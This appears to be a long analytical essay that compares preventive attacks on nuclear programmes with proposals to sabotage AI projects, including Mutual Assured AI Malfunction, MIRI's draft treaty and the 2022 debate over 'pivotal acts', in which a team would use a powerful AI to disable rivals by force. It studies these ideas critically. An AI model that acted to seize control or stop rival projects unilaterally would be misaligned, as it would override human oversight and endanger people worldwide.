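*Revisiting Osirak*, by the political scientist Braut-Hegghammer, draws on new Iraqi sources to assess what the raid achieved. She found that it led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, which it had not had before. Losing the reactor also forced the Iraqis to take a harder and slower technical route. Their programme was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

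The new programme was also much larger. According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and funding at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, and Iraq had begun work on the weapon itself by 1987.

Defenders of the raid say it delayed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Without a reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which is a large industrial task, and it had not finished when an American-led coalition bombed Tuwaitha again in 1991. Sceptics answer that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried. On that view, Israel destroyed a reactor that was unlikely to produce a bomb and gave Saddam a reason to try a more promising method.

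Nobody can know what Iraq would have done with the reactor. But the raid's good reputation depends partly on the 1991 war, which began because Iraq had invaded Kuwait, something the Israeli planners could not have counted on. The Modern War Institute thinks that without the war, Iraq's enlarged nuclear programme might have produced a bomb. It cites the political scientist Scott Silverstone, who uses the term "preventive war paradox" for an attack that succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

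### How much an attack has to destroy

An attack can backfire if the project's owners respond by working faster. Suppose a project needs *W* more years at its present pace, an attack destroys *A* years' worth of work, and the owners then work *k* times as fast. They now need (*W* + *A*)/*k* years, so the attack delays them only if *A* is greater than (*k* − 1) × *W*. The figures below are invented.

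| Project | *W* | *A* | *k* | Years needed after the attack | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from finished, owners do not speed up | 10 | 5 | 1 | 15 | 5 years later |
| Far from finished, owners double their pace | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7.5 | 2.5 years sooner |
| Nearly finished, most of the work destroyed | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 years later |
| Nearly finished, most of the work survives | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | Half a year sooner |

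Attacking a half-hearted project early is risky because the owners have plenty of time for extra effort to produce results. Attacking late gives them less time, but by then they may have knowledge and material that bombs can't reach. Measuring *k* by spending overstates it, since ten times the budget never makes scientists work ten times as fast.

The Belfer Center's policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* concludes that attacks may halt a programme for a while, but that a country with advanced nuclear skills may respond in ways that make the danger worse. An attack can also drive the work underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Fuhrmann surveys attacks on nuclear facilities in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* and notes that they are relatively rare, so the evidence comes from few cases.

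### Syria, and the Stuxnet worm

In the attack most often called a success, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in Syria's eastern desert, on 6 September 2007. American officials later identified it as a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, cleared the site and did not retaliate, and no second reactor is known.

In a newspaper column, *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, Chellaney (2025) says that Israel's strike delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. That may be true, but those ambitions are much less dangerous without a reactor. Syria had relied on foreign builders, so it lost much that it could not replace by itself. Israel also kept silent about the raid for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to do nothing. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very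 hard anyway, so the raid does not fully explain why Syria did not rebuild.

Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly made by the United States and Israel, sabotaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant used centrifuges, fast-spinning tubes that separate the kind of uranium useful in bombs from the rest. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts usually estimate that it destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran replaced them, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Estimates of how long the sabotage delayed Iran's nuclear program run from almost no time to about two years.

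Stuxnet also spread beyond its target, and in 2010 security companies found it on tens of thousands of computers, many outside Iran. It did little damage outside Iran because its developers had programmed it to act only on equipment arranged like that at Natanz. This restriction worked better than the precautions in Welchia, the worm that flooded the networks it was meant to repair. But the developers could not recall Stuxnet, and anyone who found a copy could study how it worked.

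### Iran since June 2025

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. A 2015 agreement, now defunct, limited Iran to 3.67%. By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60%. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the separation work needed to reach 90%, so a small plant could do the rest. Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, has said that the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one (Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*). Iran says that its programme is peaceful.

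On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing on 13 June, so the visit never took place. The IAEA still does not know the plant's condition or exact location, according to *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026).

Most of the later dates come from the Iranian news site Tabnak's Persian text of an IAEA report and from the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

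| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel bombs Iran; the United States hits three nuclear sites on 22 June; the IAEA then withdraws its inspectors for their safety |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the IAEA agree in Cairo on terms for new inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran declares the Cairo agreement over, after the United Nations has restored sanctions |
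| 28 February 2026 | A second war begins, in which Israel and the United States strike nuclear sites again |
| 9 September 2026 | The IAEA's board votes 23 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council |
| 13 November 2026 | The IAEA says it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted no nuclear material |

The strikes of June 2025 seem to have stopped work at Iran's publicly known nuclear plants. Grossi said in autumn 2026 that he saw no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. This is some evidence for Donald Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's programme, but no independent inspector has been inside the sites to check.

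Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the attacks, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since the attacks, the IAEA has been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of more enriched uranium or its 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium. Grossi said in June 2026 that the "widespread impression" was that the more enriched stock was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That impression is weaker evidence than a measurement, but the lack of verification does not prove that Iran is building a bomb.

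Each side blames the other for this. The American ambassador to the IAEA said that Iran could not treat its inspection duties as optional. Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that the loss of knowledge "has a cause", namely the attacks, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. Iran could have chosen to let the inspectors in, as it did for a time at some undamaged sites. But an attacker should expect such a refusal, so the loss of knowledge still counts as a side effect of the attacks.

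The attacks destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich uranium further, but they also ended reliable monitoring of the uranium it had. That could be a worthwhile exchange if Iran was about to build a bomb, but not otherwise, because inspections would have given early warning if its plans changed. The first round of bombing also failed to settle the matter, and the second war began eight months later. By November 2026, neither fighting nor talks had brought the inspectors back.

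### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal to apply this approach to AI comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would strike back.

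They argue that the first country to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, might gain a lead that no rival could overcome, or might lose control of it and endanger everybody. Its rivals would threaten to sabotage the project before either happened, and sabotage takes far fewer resources than winning a race. They conclude that if every major power understands this, none will try to build superintelligence first.

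Governments could escalate in steps, beginning by spying on AI projects and the scientists who work on them. They could then sabotage a project covertly, for example by corrupting a training run, and after that attack it openly over computer networks. The last step would be physical strikes, which Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes as attacks on the chips or energy supply that training depends on.

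Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments would have to maintain the arrangement deliberately, as the nuclear powers did with their standoff. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that both would remain vulnerable. For AI, they want governments to agree in advance what each step of the ladder means, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want data centres built far from cities, and inspections that AI could help to carry out. They think countries should keep large numbers of AI chips away from rogue regimes and extremists, who might not respond to threats.

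Covert sabotage conflicts with part of this plan, because a threat deters only people who know about it. Stuxnet did its damage while Iran's engineers thought their machines were faulty. A government that secretly sabotages a rival's project may likewise slow it without deterring the rival.

MAIM would also require governments to keep up the threat for as long as the danger lasted, whereas a pivotal act would have to succeed only once.

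### A treaty that allows attacks

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants a treaty that provides for the use of force. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft of such a treaty, which the United States and China would lead.

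The draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations and requires approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Some openly available models of 2025 had used four or five times the upper limit. Anyone who owns chips more powerful in total than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The draft also bans research that would make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train.

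Article XII lets a member country take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone, including a non-member, is working towards superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first, except in an emergency. The country taking action must publish its reasons and say what would make it stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and a council reviews the action afterwards. The team cites Stuxnet and the strikes of June 2025 as precedents.

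Writing these rules down could prevent some abuses, since governments already claim a right to attack threatening facilities and mostly decide the limits for themselves. But the draft makes it easier to bomb a suspected site than to inspect one at short notice. A single member can launch a military strike if it believes the conditions have been met, while a short-notice inspection needs the agreement of everyone on the council, which at first means both the United States and China.

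The unilateralist's curse applies to such a rule. If five countries can attack, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a harmless project is dangerous, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 23%. Requiring the whole council to approve an attack would lower this chance, but either leading power could then block an attack on its own secret project.

Countries outside the treaty, where the promise not to retaliate matters most, have also not made that promise. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, but they mainly argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify it. Anyone who accepts that figure has reason to tolerate serious side effects, as patients with brain tumours do, but not someone who puts the danger much lower or doubts that bombing would reduce it.

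### Knowing when to attack

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that the nuclear standoff depends on a clear red line, which AI lacks. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI projects improve gradually, with no obvious moment when one becomes a bid for superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly argues that a threat works only if the forbidden activity is clearly defined and visible to others, and the country making the threat is able and willing to carry it out.

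*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends MAIM against its critics and again stresses the need for stabilizing measures. An agreed ladder of responses helps a government interpret an attack after it has happened, but doesn't establish when to take the first step. The treaty's numerical limits are better for that, but they will become outdated quickly because developers keep finding ways to get more capable systems from the same amount of computation.

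Governments could describe a nuclear programme far more precisely than anybody can yet describe an AI project, and they still disagreed about when it was dangerous. Experts have argued for decades about whether Osirak could have produced a bomb. Inspectors had measured Iran's uranium to a tenth of a kilogram, and Iran had been above the 3.67% enrichment limit for about six years before Israel attacked. The measurements showed how far Iran had got, but the decision to bomb depended on a guess about what Iran intended to do next. Anyone attacking an AI project would have to guess both how far the project had got and what its developers intended to do next.

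### Software survives the building

An attack that destroys a reactor wipes out years of construction, but a trained AI system is a file. A system with a trillion numerical parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Developers save copies during training, so a project that lost its data centre could continue from the last copy once it had other chips. In the arithmetic above, *A* would be almost entirely the time needed to replace the chips.

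This makes the timing of an attack critical. Bombing a data centre halfway through a training run could delay the result by as long as it takes to replace the machines. Once training is over, somebody may already have copied the system to another country. A late attack could still limit the system's use, because running many copies takes a lot of chips, but the attacker would have to find all the chips. Scher and colleagues argue for halting development early, partly because controlling what people do with existing systems would require much more intrusive monitoring.

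*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that treats deterrence as one alternative to an AI race, adds that bombing data centres does not stop algorithms and chips from improving. According to the paper, deterrence would slow progress for a while but not halt it permanently. A figure in the MIRI draft gives some idea of how long the slowdown might last. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. If that continued, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. In eight years it would need about 15, which is fewer than the treaty would let people keep without monitoring. Better chips would shorten these times further.

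That is why the treaty bans research as well as large training runs. It is doubtful that such a ban could work, because a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research, and Scher and colleagues admit that small efforts would be hard to detect. MAIM has no comparable ban, so states would have to threaten smaller and smaller targets over time. Both plans assume, as MIRI puts it, that there is some level of progress that outsiders can observe and interrupt in time.

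### Attacking a country that can hit back

*Against racing to AGI* describes how a policy that begins with covert sabotage could end in missile strikes. AI companies will probably improve their security as the stakes rise, and may use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. If cyberattacks stop working, governments that want to maintain the threat will have only physical attacks left. Governments might also hit the wrong building or act on false information, and such a mistake could lead to nuclear war.

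The usual reply is that the alternative is also dangerous. A country that is losing a race to superintelligence might start a war to avoid defeat, and *Against racing to AGI* leaves open which course is riskier. The remedies that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose, such as remote data centres and agreed steps, would probably reduce deaths in a first strike, but it is less clear that they would prevent a second one.

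The nuclear cases are of limited help for judging attacks on AI projects, because none of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Iraq was already fighting Iran in 1981 and could not take on Israel as well. Syria could pretend that the building it lost was empty. Iran fought back after the 2025 attack, which led to twelve days of war, and a longer war followed the next year. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. Governments have mostly bombed nuclear plants when they thought they could bear the response. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that past sabotage has typically taken place in wartime. A strike by the United States or China on the other would have no real precedent.

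Stuxnet is the most encouraging example because it damaged an important facility without starting a war, but it was exceptional. *Against racing to AGI* points out that even countries with strong cyber forces have carried out few very damaging attacks, including in wartime.

### Hidden projects and visible data centres

Of the objections to such attacks, the nuclear record best supports the one that they drive projects into hiding. Iraq's secret programme began after the attack on Osirak. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says that his country built underground sites because the United States and Israel threatened to attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He has an obvious interest in saying so, and a country that wanted a secret bomb would also build underground. Secrecy aside, though, it is hard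 to think of a good reason to put an enrichment plant inside a mountain unless someone is likely to bomb it.

A large AI project is harder to hide than an enrichment plant. A few thousand centrifuges fit into an underground hall and use little electricity. If each AI chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 100,000 chips need 140 megawatts, enough for a small city. The power lines, cooling equipment and waste heat are visible from outside. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that burying a data centre would be slow and expensive, which would give rivals time to notice. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments can also track where they go.

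This advantage will shrink if projects need fewer chips. It also applies only to finding a data centre. From outside, a building where a company trains a dangerous system looks much like one where its systems answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues say that power use and network traffic give some clues, but that reliable monitoring would probably require cameras, devices on the chips and inspectors on site.

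Inspectors need the owner's cooperation, and the threat of attack makes that harder to get. A government that declares all its chips, as the treaty requires, also gives every other member a list of targets. The Business Times reports that military action against Iran followed the IAEA's findings in both 2025 and 2026, and that Iran accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' authority as cover for the strikes. Even if this accusation is unfair, it could persuade other governments to keep their data centres secret.

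The treaty draft mentions that the United States and China could avoid this by fitting each other's data centres with kill switches that permanently disable the chips. Each could then stop the other without bombs, provided that neither found a way to remove the switches and hackers never gained control of them.

### What the delay is for

Bombing or the threat of it can delay a dangerous programme, but other people have to make use of the delay. In Iraq, the years after 1981 mattered because a war that nobody had planned for ended the programme. In Iran, diplomats have not turned the delay into an agreement. Supporters of slowing AI have a more definite plan for using a delay, which is to solve the technical problem of making powerful systems do what people intend.

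*Against racing to AGI* accepts that deterrence could provide some of the necessary years. It also describes an argument that deterrence could make AI harder to control, because countries that constantly threaten each other's AI projects may train their systems to watch, outwit and overpower a rival. The paper leaves open how much difference this would make, since governments would probably train their AI to favour their own side anyway.

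*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), from the research organization RAND, proposes an alternative to sabotage. It advises the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival's progress would be less alarming and an attack less tempting. This would keep more choices open than bombing does. However, the strategy is meant for surviving competition between countries, not for slowing AI down, and it would help much less if the danger came from an AI system that its own developers could not control.

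## Pivotal acts: proposals to stop all dangerous AI projects with one action

Some AI safety researchers think that the first team able to build a powerful enough AI should use it to carry out a pivotal act, a single action that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. This would go much further than bombing a data centre, which delays one project. Nobody is known to have attempted a pivotal act, so supporters and critics rely on arguments, most of which they published on web forums in 2022.

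### What counts as pivotal

The term "pivotal act" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that he largely wrote, defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck with a few aces until an ace appears. Each ace is a superintelligence, red if the outcome is good and black if it is fatal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but one that raised it from 50% to 51%, though very welcome, would not count because the game would be much the same.

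By this definition, a pivotal act need not harm anyone. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that makes software copies of fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give them about 27 years each day to work on making AI safe. Curing cancer doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't stop dangerous AI from being built.

Arbital asks readers not to stretch the term, since people would otherwise be tempted to describe ordinary research as world-saving, but people have stretched it anyway. The forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* describes how the term spread after 2020 among people who had mostly picked it up from context. It criticizes some of them for using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. Critics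 of pivotal acts usually have in mind a forcible attack on other AI projects, and most of the argument has been about that kind of act.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, starts from the claim that an AI far more capable than people would kill everyone unless its developers had aligned it, that is, made it reliably pursue the goals they intended. They would have to succeed on the first serious attempt, because nobody would survive to learn from a failure.

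He then argues that holding back only postpones the problem. Chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so he expects that two years after the leading team becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. If every large company and government refrained, smaller groups would gain that ability later, unless the whole world stopped improving computer hardware and software. Yudkowsky saw little prospect of that in 2022, when the heads of some large AI laboratories openly scorned the subject.

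Building a safe but weak AI doesn't help either, because another team will build a stronger one. The first capable team therefore has to take an action large enough to stop the others while it is still ahead.

Yudkowsky also thinks that no AI could do this while it was still too weak to be dangerous. If a weak AI could do it, people could probably do it now without one. An AI that posts good arguments on social media may be harmless, but it would not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. Stopping the rival means overcoming people who are about as clever as the team and don't want to be stopped. An AI that could do that could also kill everyone, and its safety would depend on its design holding up while it worked, as a nuclear reactor's does. The team couldn't rehearse, because other people would notice the first failed attempt.

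These steps explain why the problem is hard, but they aren't a plan. Yudkowsky does not say that any team knew how to carry out a pivotal act safely, and he thought nobody was on course to learn in time. He set a low standard for success and would have accepted an AI that carried out the act with a slightly less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

### "Burn all GPUs"

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train and run most AI systems. An AI would design microscopic machines to do this. *AGI Ruin* says he does not advocate it, though people often quote it as his plan. The machines would have to find chips all over the world, and he thinks aligning an AI to control the machines would be needlessly difficult.

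Yudkowsky chose the example of burning every GPU as a mild overestimate of the power that a pivotal act requires. Anyone with a method for aligning AI can test it by asking whether it would still work on a system powerful enough to do that. He says many clever-sounding proposals fail this test because they would control only a much weaker system.

He also chose this example because he thought every known pivotal act was too extreme to discuss publicly, and he could honestly say he did not support this one. That leaves outsiders with little to examine, because they can't estimate the side effects of an intervention without knowing what it is.

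### Harm before anyone acts

When AI safety researcher Andrew Critch wrote *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first company to develop AGI should shut down the others by force. He agrees with them that AGI could cause human extinction, and that other AGI projects would probably cause it eventually if the world let them continue. But he rejects their remedy, which might involve hacking competitors, destroying their hardware with tiny robots, or threatening them until they closed.

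Critch's main argument is that a company would do harm merely by planning a pivotal act. Rivals would hear of the plan, if only because employees change jobs. They would fear losing any say over the future, and might also fear for their physical safety, since a raid on their machines could injure people. Critch expects them to hurry and take more risks with their own AI systems.

Planning the act would also damage the company itself. Other institutions would be reluctant to work with it. It would need staff willing to break into other people's property for the greater good, and its managers would have to worry that an employee might leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company. After years of preparation, the team would feel pressure to act before anyone could stop it. These side effects would come before the intervention, and giving up the plan might not make rivals trust the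 company again.

Governments that threatened sabotage under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would also frighten their rivals, but those rivals could avoid sabotage by not trying to build superintelligence. By contrast, a company that expects a competitor to carry out a pivotal act gains no safety by slowing down, and its best defence may be to finish first.

Critch offers predictions here without data. He notes that the leading AI companies did not endorse such plans in 2022, so nobody could observe what happens around a company that does. *Claim: Credible plans for a “pivotal act” may drive AI race dynamics* expresses his worry about racing mathematically. It includes a caveat that the results were not carefully checked, but the simplest case is easy to work out by hand.

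Suppose two equally capable companies each decide whether to race to build AGI. A catastrophe is worth −1 to both, no AGI is worth 0, and the first friendly AGI is worth 1 to the company that builds it and 0 to its rival. Each attempt to build AGI has a 60% chance of ending in catastrophe. If both companies race, the world runs that risk once if the winner can shut the loser down, and twice if it can't. The table shows the average result for one company.

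| What the company does | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | −0.6 |
| Races, and the winner can stop the loser | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Races, and neither can stop the other | −0.2 | −0.76 |

Neither company would start a race alone, because −0.2 is worse than 0. But if one expects the other to race, and the winner can stop the loser, it does better by joining in (−0.4 instead of −0.6). If neither can stop the other, joining in makes its result worse (−0.76 instead of −0.6). So in this example, suspicion alone can start a race, but only if pivotal acts are possible.

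The same figures also support Yudkowsky's argument. If both companies would race anyway, a winner who can stop the loser reduces the chance of catastrophe from 84% to 60%. In this model, whether pivotal acts make the world safer depends on whether the companies would have raced without them.

### Whether governments would act instead

Critch thinks supporters of pivotal acts wrongly assume the company building AGI must do everything itself. Before reaching AGI, the company would probably develop other surprising abilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not taken the danger seriously. Those outsiders could then help regulate AI. Critch does want humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI companies to prepare them.

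John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied under the post that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though they had ideas for regulating it and frightening demonstrations of what it could do. Yudkowsky told Critch to get that research banned first, since doing so ought to be vastly simpler than Critch's proposals for AI.

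The American record since then partly supports both sides, because the government has twice halted risky research but has struggled to settle on lasting rules even within one country. According to Zimmer and Anthes (2025), the government stopped all federal funding in 2014 for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous, then lifted the ban in 2017 and introduced a review procedure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered stricter rules within 120 days and a pause in domestic research until they were ready, according to Think Global Health. Reason (2025) reported that the government missed that deadline, and in August 2026 Stanford EHS's *Dual Use Research of Concern*, a guidance page for the university's scientists, still listed the new rules as awaited.

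Wentworth thought that AI would be harder to regulate than viruses, because everybody knows what a plague looks like and nobody stands to earn a fortune from gain-of-function research. Another commenter thought that states might respond more firmly to AI, because an AI that could overthrow a government would threaten the state itself, whereas dangerous viruses mainly threaten individuals.

Wentworth also complained that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the problems of getting all the major governments to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was analysing the act and neglecting the fear and panic that preparing for it would cause. Wentworth replied that the comparison was still missing. He believed that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after allowing for how rivals would react.

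Wentworth was right that the comparison matters, but his estimate is hard to believe. "Multiple orders of magnitude" means at least a hundredfold, so if a team had a 10% chance of carrying out its act successfully, joint action by governments would have a chance of 0.1% or less. Pessimism about governments is reasonable, but virus research alone cannot justify a figure that low.

### Acting only if the chance arises

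The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a compromise under the same post. He agreed that founding a company to commit a pivotal act was not necessarily a good idea, but thought that a well-meaning team that happened to be able to commit one probably should. By then, the team's success would be evidence that others were close behind and that existing regulation was too weak to stop them. Well-meaning teams would not need to race one another under this norm, since each would be content for any of the others to act.

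Alexander recognized that a team might act with an AI it wrongly believed to be aligned. He treated this as a matter for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and asked whether there was any reason to expect teams to make systematic mistakes about it. The unilateralist's curse is one such reason, because even if the teams' errors were unbiased, the team most likely to act would be the one that most overrated the safety of its own AI.

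His norm might not avoid Critch's problem either. Rivals could struggle to tell a company working towards a pivotal act from one that would merely commit it if it could, and they would have reason to fear both.

### Who would prevent the rebuilding

Another of Critch's readers asked what a team should do after destroying the world's GPUs. Every government would regard the team as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the chip factories in a more hostile atmosphere. Iraq had already reacted this way to a much smaller attack, starting a secret weapons programme after it lost one reactor. To prevent the rebuilding, the team would need an AI that could defeat every army, and the team would then have to become the world's government or control the existing ones.

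A defender conceded that melting the GPUs would not count as a pivotal act unless something also prevented the production of new ones. He suggested AI-written propaganda, or microscopic machines that kept destroying GPUs and were very hard to eradicate, though he did not claim that either was realistic. The critic replied that propaganda on that scale would be another way of ruling the world, and that people would find ways around whatever test the machines used to identify GPUs. Such machines would also spread on their own, so if they attacked the wrong kind of chip, their makers might be unable to recall them, just as Queensland could not recall its toads.

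This objection seriously weakens the case for a pivotal act, because much of the appeal is that the act has to succeed only once. If the team must prevent rebuilding for decades, it would in effect have to become a permanent government. Its members would have to control the AI, stay in power and choose honest successors, and a failure at any of these could make the result much worse.

Some supporters prefer gentler versions. One suggested using AGI to create thousands of fast-running software copies of the best human thinkers. The copies could watch AI projects around the world and intervene only where something dangerous was about to happen. This would destroy far less property, but a small group would still have to watch everyone else. Other commenters doubted that anyone could copy human brains before AI became much more dangerous.

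### A process instead of an act

Critch replied directly to *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak act would be enough. But if any single act powerful enough to work is also dangerous, he thinks humanity should try to reach the same result through a "pivotal process" of many smaller steps by different states and companies. Such a process can avoid changing the whole world at once, and it would alarm other governments and companies less. He admits that coordinating it would be very difficult and does not predict that it would succeed.

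Critch's example was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet combined with devices that would disable hardware running rogue AI. Commenting on Critch's post, Yudkowsky asked who would control those devices, how they would monitor every computer, and what violence countries would face if they refused. He said he had talked about burning GPUs to be frank that such things were scary, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder mainly because it was vague.

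That criticism is fair, since several governments can coerce people just as one company can. Still, dividing the work would let governments notice a bad result early and refuse to take the next step, a choice nobody would have after a successful unilateral act.

Another commenter objected that looking for pivotal acts makes people ignore gradual improvements, such as a process likely to persuade 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If it persuaded a fifth of the remaining developers every year, about a third would still be unpersuaded after five years and about a tenth after ten. That would not be enough if a single careless team can kill everyone, but it could make regulation much easier, because most of the industry would no longer resist it.

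### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Much of this dispute concerns facts nobody can check yet, such as how likely an unaligned AGI is to kill everyone, how long the leading team would stay ahead, and what governments would do if they saw clear evidence of danger. Some people say such facts would change their minds. One forum user, who expected AGI to arrive slowly, said they would be much more open to dramatic acts if a single laboratory were about to develop an AI that could destroy the world.

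Wentworth imagined a harmless virus that made people immune to all other viruses, and asked whether someone should release it if it worked exactly as advertised. He thought the answer was obviously yes, because many people would die while regulators spent a decade or more considering it. Someone who says no may believe that nobody has the right to treat billions of people without their consent, and more evidence about the virus would not change that view. But a person who says no because nobody could know that the virus was harmless is making a factual objection, and successful tests might change their mind.

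Values also affect how people compare the possible failures. Someone who thinks permanent rule by a small group would be almost as bad as extinction will want a pivotal act to have a much better chance of ending well than someone who cares only about survival would.

### How certain a team would have to be

A risky pivotal act makes most sense when people will probably die without it, as with surgery on a dying patient. If survival is all that matters, an act with a 40% chance of success is worth trying when people's chance of surviving without it is below 40%. Yudkowsky's willingness to risk a billion deaths follows from his belief that otherwise everyone will almost certainly die. Someone who puts the danger from AI at 10% would consider the same act far more dangerous than the AI projects it was meant to stop.

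The team would also have to believe that it could learn little by waiting. Suppose, with invented figures, that its act has a 40% chance of success now. If it waits a year, it has a 20% chance of finding something better, such as a treaty or a well-tested AI, which would have an 80% chance of success. If nobody destroys the world during that year, the team's average chance of success after waiting is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%. Waiting is therefore better if the risk of destruction during the year is below about 17%. If the chance of finding something better is only 2%, the average is 40.8%, and waiting is better only if the risk is below about 2%.

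Yudkowsky's own timetable may leave some time to wait. If rivals are up to two years behind, the leading team could use the first months to test its AI or show it to governments. One of his defenders answered that careful teams will work more slowly than careless ones, so they may have little or no lead, and he considered any unnecessary delay suicidal. Working out the right course in advance would require knowing how large the lead will be.

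The same defender rejected the comparison with a desperate gamble, saying a pivotal act was more like "a very specific key" for a very specific lock. That would be a good answer if the team knew the act would work. But according to *AGI Ruin*, the team would be using an AI of unprecedented power in a situation it could not rehearse, so the possible results would still range from rescue to extinction.

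Yudkowsky and some who share his outlook accept both premises, that catastrophe is nearly certain and that waiting offers little. Critch accepts that the danger is grave but thinks there is a lot to gain from showing others the evidence. A commenter on Critch's second post was equally willing to consider strange solutions, but saw only a 2–5% chance that acts planned as pivotal acts would turn out to be the answer.

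### From one team to a treaty

MIRI has since turned to governments, and its 2025 draft treaty calls for an international halt to superintelligence development. *AGI Ruin* had said that restraint would only buy time unless both hardware and software progress stopped everywhere. The draft's limits on chips and research would partly meet that condition.

Governments could enforce such a treaty without using a dangerous AI, which avoids the hardest technical problem in Yudkowsky's argument. But the treaty needs the political cooperation that he and Wentworth considered so unlikely in 2022. A single member could also still attack a suspected project unilaterally.

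The treaty might not be pivotal by Arbital's strict definition. Arbital classes a unified world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, and a treaty that countries could leave would be weaker than that. That weakness also makes the treaty easier to correct, because governments could amend or abandon it if it turned out to be bad, while nobody could vote out a team whose AI had already defeated every army.

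## Off switches: halting AI systems in ways that can be undone

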